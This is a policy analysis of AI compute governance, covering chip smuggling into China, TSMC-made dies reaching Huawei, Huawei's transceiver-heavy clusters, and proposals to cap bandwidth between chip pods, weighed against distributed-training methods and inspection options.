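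At $50,000 a chip, the price in the H100 order, $2 billion would buy 40,000 chips, so a single case of that size would account for more than a quarter of the median estimate for 2024. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case also allege that the group used dummy servers to deceive auditors. An auditor who only counts servers can miss the dummies, but a dummy could not sign a random number with a real chip's key.

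BIS has few people to find such schemes. Grunewald and Fist report that it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit its investigations inside China. They want Congress to increase BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes the sponsor's office as saying that reports have identified at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each.

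Governments can also approve more chips for export than smugglers move. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about six times the median estimate for smuggling in 2024. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later said it had halted shipments of its H200, the most advanced chip it could sell to China.

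### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

A register of finished NVIDIA chips would have missed what may be the largest leak. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip and found a die made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC had been supplying chips with a matching design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. TSMC stopped those shipments and told the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

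Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and Huawei had all of them. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies. Allen reported that about three-quarters of the chips survived this assembly, so two million dies would yield around 750,000 chips. Each chip's peak speed is roughly 80% of an H100's, so together they would equal about 590,000 H100s on paper, or four times the median estimate of a year's smuggling. Huawei would also need enough high-bandwidth memory to finish them.

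The leak happened at the most concentrated point in the supply chain. TSMC knew exactly how many dies it had produced and who had ordered them, but apparently not who the real customer was. Counting dies at the factory therefore has to include checks on the companies placing the orders. In 2025, BIS sought to require such checks by presuming that large processors from unapproved designers are controlled AI chips.

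### Would networking parts leak more?

If expensive chips from a few makers get past export controls on this scale, cheap transceivers from dozens of makers would probably do so even more. That inference is reasonable, but chip smuggling alone doesn't establish it, because chips are unusually attractive to smugglers: they pack so much value into a small box. The $120 million that bought 2,400 H100s would buy about 200,000 transceivers at $600 each, so a smuggler would have to move far more items for the same revenue.

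The stronger reason to expect controls on networking hardware to fail is that Chinese buyers can order transceivers from domestic suppliers. They need smugglers only for the best AI chips, which have no Chinese equivalent.

The chip controls seem to have limited the scale of Chinese computing. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper chips in 2024, more than three times the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China that year. Without controls, Chinese companies could have placed similarly large orders directly.

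The evidence on the cost of smuggled chips is mixed. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips did not cost much more than legal ones in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that servers with NVIDIA's newer B200 chips were selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States. A premium of that size would add tens of millions of dollars to the cost of a few thousand chips, far more than it would add to the cost of their transceivers.

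### What Huawei does with 6,912 transceivers

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks into one tightly connected group. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared it with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs in a single rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Peak 16-bit performance (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 times |
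| Peak performance per chip (petaflops) | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.3 times |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 times |
| Power per petaflop (kilowatts) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 times |

Huawei's chip has less than a third of the performance of NVIDIA's, but Huawei's system is faster overall because it has over five times as many chips. Those chips are too spread out for the copper links that NVIDIA uses inside its rack, so Huawei connects them with optical transceivers. Each system needs 6,912 transceivers of 400 gigabits a second, with 5,376 for links within the system and 1,536 for links to other systems. This is 18 transceivers per chip, compared with two to six in the networks that join NVIDIA's chips or servers. At $300 each, the transceivers would cost about $2 million per system.

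The main penalty is higher electricity use, mostly by the chips. SemiAnalysis says the transceivers are linear. At about 4 watts each, they would draw 28 kilowatts, or 5% of the system's total. Huawei's system uses about 190 kilowatts more than one NVIDIA rack for the same peak performance. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs around $130,000 a year, which is small compared with the rack's price of roughly $3 million. Huawei can afford that cost wherever the grid has enough spare power.

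Peak performance overstates what developers get in practice. Huawei researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, using 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. But in August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips and had gone back to NVIDIA chips for training. NVIDIA has since begun selling its faster Vera Rubin systems.

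The complement argument still applies to Huawei. Matching the peak performance of 100,000 H100s would take about 330 CloudMatrix systems, which would contain 127,000 chips and 2.3 million transceivers and draw 185 megawatts. Chinese makers could supply the transceivers with perhaps a quarter of the capacity they don't use for North American exports. The chips would be harder to get. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and the systems would need almost two-thirds of that maximum. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, so the shortage may be easing.

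Restricting American network parts would do little to stop Huawei from building such a cluster. Huawei uses its own switches, and linear transceivers work without the signal processors that the United States could most easily withhold. Limiting these clusters would require restricting the supply of dies, memory and chip-making equipment. To know how much compute China has, a foreign government would also need to count Ascend chips made in Chinese factories that its inspectors can't enter. A directory of only the best American chips would include none of the 127,000 Ascend chips.

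## Can the links between chips be limited inside the data centre instead?

A register can show where 100,000 AI chips are, but not whether they are training one model together or running finished models in small groups. That depends on how their owner has connected them. Some proposals would divide the chips into pods of perhaps a hundred, with fast links inside each pod and only a very slow link to the outside. The owner could still run most finished models but would struggle to train a large new one across many pods. An official who could check the pods' outside links wouldn't need to know how many transceivers the owner had bought.

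### Chips that accept only their own pod

In October 2023, in the same document that abolished the 600-gigabyte test, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked companies how they might stop buyers from combining many controlled chips to train large models. Products with such a limit could become exempt from the chip controls. BIS gave the example of a set of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange at most 1 gigabyte a second with the outside, in at least one direction. Each device would use a secret key to prove its identity to the others. BIS offered this example for public comment, and it did not become a rule. The 600-gigabyte test had slowed the links between neighbouring chips, whereas this design would keep those links fast and slow the ones between groups.

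A 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and co-authors called the pre-configured pod a "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it would work. Each chip is authorised to connect at high speed only to the others in its pod. A protected circuit, the root of trust, attests to the chip's identity and software. If the chip detects altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, it stops working. A variant, the adjustable cap, limits how many other chips each one may connect to, rather than which ones. A regulator could raise or lower that number later.

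Such a limit is attractive for export control because it stays with the chip, even if someone smuggles a pod to another country. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, would extend export controls to less secure chips, and gives fixed sets and bandwidth limits as examples of suitable security features.

Nobody has settled which component should enforce the limit. Switches and network cards have information only about the devices directly connected to them. Management software has information about the whole cluster, but the owner controls it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chips could encrypt everything they send, so that whoever issues the keys decides which chips can decrypt each other's data. NVIDIA's H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but its NVLink ports would probably need similar circuits.

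Chips fail, so a pod shrinks over time unless it can accept replacements, and accepting them gives an attacker a way to add chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge for all the others, because in data parallelism the pods only have to exchange averaged gradients. If one chip in a pod of 128 were enough, the owner would have to defeat the protection on less than 1% of the chips.

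### Slow equipment around chips already installed

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes putting the limit in the network instead. Equipment at the edge of each pod would have a physical switch with two positions, one for very slow traffic (for example, 1 megabit a second) and one for normal speeds (for example, 400 gigabits a second). Cameras and random visits would confirm that the equipment was in place and the switch was in the right position. This would work with chips that companies already own, and inspectors would not need to see the companies' models, data or code.

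Scher and Thiergart rate the idea as highly feasible and think it would take less than two years, because it needs only small changes to existing technology. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* lends some support, concluding that companies could already use proven technology to build sites that run finished models and have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. But a company that builds such a site for its own protection wants the restrictions to hold, whereas inspectors under a treaty would have to assume that the owner might be trying to get around the restrictions.

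The two designs also differ in how easily a government could abandon them. A country that left the treaty could replace the slow equipment and have a large training cluster again, whereas an owner of fixed sets would have to break the chips' security or buy new chips. Scher and Thiergart see the easier reversal partly as an advantage, because governments may be more willing to accept a limit they can undo.

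### Gradients and text

A slow link can hinder training while still allowing ordinary use, because text is tiny compared with gradients. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. For most of the training run, Meta used groups of 128 H100s, and each group processed its own share of the text. Scher and Thiergart use 128 H100s as their pod size.

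The cluster updated the model about every 6.2 seconds. For each update, a pod had to send its gradients and receive the average across all pods. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes in each direction, or 131 gigabytes a second.

Running the finished model requires far less communication, as long as the whole model fits inside the pod. Llama has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any of them. In Meta's tests, 16 chips processed about 5,000 tokens of input a second. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 would process 40,000, which is 85 kilobytes a second. It would generate output more slowly, at about 17 kilobytes a second. The gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much capacity as the incoming text.

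Scher and Thiergart propose a limit of 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) in each direction. They set it this low because developers have ways to train with much less communication. They assume that such methods could cut the training requirement 10,000-fold, from 131 gigabytes a second to 13.1 megabytes a second. The proposed limit is about 100 times below that reduced requirement and just above the rate needed to carry the text. A pod would have to send an 8.1-gigabyte update about every ten minutes, but under the limit each update would take 18 hours.

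The limit would also hinder legitimate work. Loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so the operator would have to open the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits a second, a cheating operator could send a full set of gradients in 16 seconds during an opening. But the pods would have made about 28,000 updates on their own since the last opening, while the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite tested at most 500 updates between exchanges. The equipment could also open the fast link only for incoming data, so that the operator could load a model quickly but not send updates out quickly. BIS's example, with a limit in "at least one" direction, would allow this.

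Images are harder to handle. A one-megabyte picture would take eight seconds to leave the pod, and all 128 chips would share that link. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could handle only text, with closer oversight for those that produce images or video.

A cheating operator could also try pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers of one very deep model in different pods. The pods would exchange intermediate results, which are much smaller than gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider a model spread over 128 pods and designed to keep those results small. The limit would allow 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the operator could compress the results 100-fold. Meta's cluster processed 2.6 million tokens a second, about 2,000 times the higher figure. Pipeline parallelism is therefore a less promising way around the limit than exchanging compressed updates, although future designs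 might shrink the intermediate results further.

### How to train over slow links

Distributed training reduces the traffic of data parallelism by making the exchanges between pods less frequent and smaller.

To make exchanges between pods less frequent, each pod starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone on its own text for, say, 100 steps. It then sends the difference between its current copy and the starting one. A central server or the pods themselves average these differences and apply the result to the shared model, and every pod starts again from the new version. This requires one exchange where ordinary training requires 100. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and if they drift too far, averaging them gives a worse model than the same amount of ordinary training would.

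Pods can make each exchange smaller by sending only the largest changes and using very few bits for each. They can save what they left out and add it to a later update, so small but persistent changes eventually get through.

The early evidence for both methods came from small models. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 experiment by Douillard and colleagues in which a model with 150 million parameters did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the results were slightly worse than the baseline with 125 steps and worse still with 500. For compression, Scher and Thiergart rely on a 2023 method that made gradients 117 times smaller without harming the result, but only for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training.

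They multiply a 100-fold saving from each method to get their factor of 10,000. They acknowledge that this is imprecise, since the results come from different models and different kinds of training. If a pod trains alone for 100 steps and then sends a heavily compressed update, the model could lose more quality than it would with either method alone.

### Does the hundredfold margin still hold?

Developers have since used these methods on larger models. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on chips spread over three continents. The pods exchanged updates every 100 steps, and the chips spent about 83% of the time computing. In January 2025 Google DeepMind researchers reported that they could cut the bandwidth needed to train models with billions of parameters about 100-fold, at similar quality, partly by sending the model in pieces while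 the chips kept computing.

Covenant-72B, from early 2026, appears to be the largest run of this kind with published details. Separately owned groups of chips, connected over the internet, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers say it performs about as well as centrally trained models that used similar amounts of compute. Each group trained alone for about 30 steps and then sent an update compressed to about 2 gigabytes, roughly 1/146 of its original 32-bit size.

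Covenant-72B makes the proposed limit look fairly robust. Its methods cut traffic by a factor of about 2,200 compared with sending 16-bit gradients after every step (73 from compression and 30 from fewer exchanges). Scher and Thiergart assumed a larger reduction, of 10,000. Applied to Llama 3.1 405B, the same methods would produce updates of about 11 gigabytes. At 125 kilobytes a second, a pod would need about 25 hours to send an update it had computed in three minutes, so training would take nearly 500 times as long.

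But the developers were designing for ordinary internet connections, which are hundreds of times faster than the proposed limit. Unlike a government trying to evade a treaty, they had little reason to find out how far they could reduce the traffic by accepting a worse model or twice the training time. Covenant-72B also used only about an eightieth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so it doesn't show whether the methods work as well at the largest scale.

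The margin may be shrinking faster on the inference side, because running models has become much more efficient. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that an eight-GPU server in its public service read about 73,700 tokens a second (including text it had seen before) or wrote about 14,800. At those rates, a pod of 128 chips would take in 2.5 megabytes a second or send out 0.5. The proposed limit would slow the reading 20-fold. A limit that let all that text through would be only about a fifth of the 13.1 megabytes a second that Scher and Thiergart wanted to block.

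| Traffic across a pod's boundary | Rate per second | Compared with the proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama training, full gradients | 131 GB | 1 million times |
| BIS's example limit, up to 256 chips | 1 GB | 8,000 times |
| Llama training, after a 10,000-fold saving | 13.1 MB | 105 times |
| Text read at DeepSeek's 2025 rate | 2.5 MB | 20 times |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB | 1 |
| Text read by Llama | 85 KB | 0.7 times |
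| Text written by Llama | 17 KB | 0.1 times |

The comparison between the training and DeepSeek rows is rough because the models differ. It also leaves out text compression. Scher and Thiergart think operators could compress tokens to less than one bit each. That seems optimistic for text written by people, but even at three bits per token, DeepSeek's input would fall to about 440 kilobytes a second. A limit at that level would restore a margin of about 30.

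Smaller pods would help too. A pod of 32 chips processes a quarter as much text as a pod of 128, but its training updates are just as large, because their size depends on the model. But large models run most efficiently on many connected chips. DeepSeek spread its text generation over groups of 144 GPUs, more than the pod in the example.

BIS's figure of 1 gigabyte a second looks much too high today. It would have slowed the ordinary Llama run about 130-fold, but with the savings that Scher and Thiergart assume, a pod would need only eight seconds of every ten minutes to send its update. A regulator would need to revise any limit regularly, like the speed thresholds in export rules.

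The limit on chips per pod would also need revising. With no communication between pods, 128 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about six years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The same number of NVIDIA's GB200 chips would take two and a half years, and 256 of them, the number in BIS's example, would take about 15 months.

### When the chips write the training data

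These limits are meant to leave inference, running a finished model, almost unaffected. But developers now also use inference to make new models. They use existing models to write synthetic training data, and in reinforcement learning a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that scored well. In both cases, chips may spend more time generating text than updating the model.

Public figures on how much compute goes into this vary widely. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the initial training. DeepSeek reported later that year that everything after the initial training of its V3.2 model had used a little over 10% as much compute as the initial training. Neither figure separates generating outputs from updating the model, so they don't show exactly how much of the work could be done over a slow link.

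Scher and Thiergart concede that their limits would not stop this kind of inference. At the Llama rate of 8,000 tokens a second per pod, 100,000 chips divided into separate pods could generate about 540 billion tokens a day. In four weeks they would produce as much text as DeepSeek used to train V3. All of it could leave through the slow links. Much of it might be worth discarding, but the developer could keep the best.

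The limit is a bigger obstacle to reinforcement learning, because the pods need fresh copies of the model as it improves. In May 2025 Prime Intellect used chips in many places to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. A copy of a model that size takes up 64 gigabytes and would take six days to send over the proposed link. By then the training cluster would have produced a much newer version. The operator could load a new copy whenever the fast link opened, but the pods would still be using a model up to two days old. Sending only the changes would reduce the delay. Synthetic data generation doesn't have this problem, because it can use the same model for months.

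The developer would still need a cluster with fast links to train on the results. If the rules allowed a small one, or the developer had a hidden one, thousands of limited pods could legally supply it with data. Regulators could make the pods too small to run the best models. For example, a pod of eight H100s doesn't have enough memory to hold Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter. But smaller pods would also restrict the ordinary uses that the limits were supposed to spare.

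### What inspectors would look for

Under the pod scheme, an inspector starts with a declared building and a plan of its pods. If 100,000 chips were divided into pods of 128, the inspector would have 782 pod boundaries to check, compared with 200,000 to 600,000 transceivers in an ordinary cluster of that size.

An owner who wanted to assemble 10,000 of those chips in secret would have to connect 79 pods, about a tenth of the total. If inspectors reliably recognised illegal links, checking 29 random pods would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they missed half the illegal links in the pods they checked, they would need to check 59 for the same chance. A small team could manage either number.

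Such a limit would be hard to enforce because almost any link would be fast enough for distributed training. An ordinary 1-gigabit office cable carries 1,000 times the proposed limit and almost ten times what distributed training would need. So inspectors would have to examine the servers' management and storage connections as well as the main network. Scher and Thiergart note that a hidden radio transmitter as fast as a 5G phone, at about 500 megabits a second, could also be enough. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals.

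Someone could also carry data between pods by hand. A technician who moved a one-terabyte drive once a day would transfer nearly 12 megabytes a second on average, close to the 13.1 that distributed training would need. But the pods would have to train alone for about 14,000 steps between deliveries, so this would probably work badly unless the deliveries were much more frequent. Guards and cameras would do more to prevent this than any record of network parts.

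The hardware's layout affects how easy it is to find an extra link. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, the fast copper connections stay inside, so an inspector can concentrate on the cables that leave the rack. In Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, thousands of fibres join the 16 racks, so one extra fibre would be much harder to notice.

The equipment that enforces the limit also has to be genuine. Scher and Thiergart would monitor its supply chain, because a maker or owner could modify a supposedly slow device to run faster. This again requires custody records and serial numbers, but only for perhaps a thousand special devices at a large site, made by suppliers that both sides have approved. RAND's principle of using minimal, purpose-built parts would help, because a device with few functions is easier to check than a modern switch with a large body of software.

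Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspections, because absolute protection against tampering is unrealistic. A broken seal shows inspectors that someone has opened a device, even if it couldn't stop them. Inspectors enforcing network limits would have to notice quickly, because 100,000 reconnected H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. If they checked the seals once a month, they would discover the violation after the training run had finished, so the site would need live cameras or alarms.

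Inspectors could also look for signs of training in a site's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the data centres' operators weren't trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A physical limit on the links, by contrast, doesn't depend on recognising what the chips are doing.

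None of these checks reveals an undeclared data centre. Such a site has no slow equipment or cameras, and its owner can buy ordinary switches and transceivers. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track AI chips from the factory, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Location checks could help confirm that the chips stayed where their owners had declared them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats fixed sets as one part of a system that also needs a chip registry, custody records and legal limits on production and sales. It warns that such a system could fail if any of its main parts were missing.

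Distributed training makes hidden sites more dangerous, because several small ones can do the work of a large one. Scher and Thiergart think a group of sites with about 5,000 chips each might be enough for a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Owners of hidden sites could also choose any link speed they liked. An ordinary leased fibre line between two buildings would have far more capacity than Covenant-72B needed.
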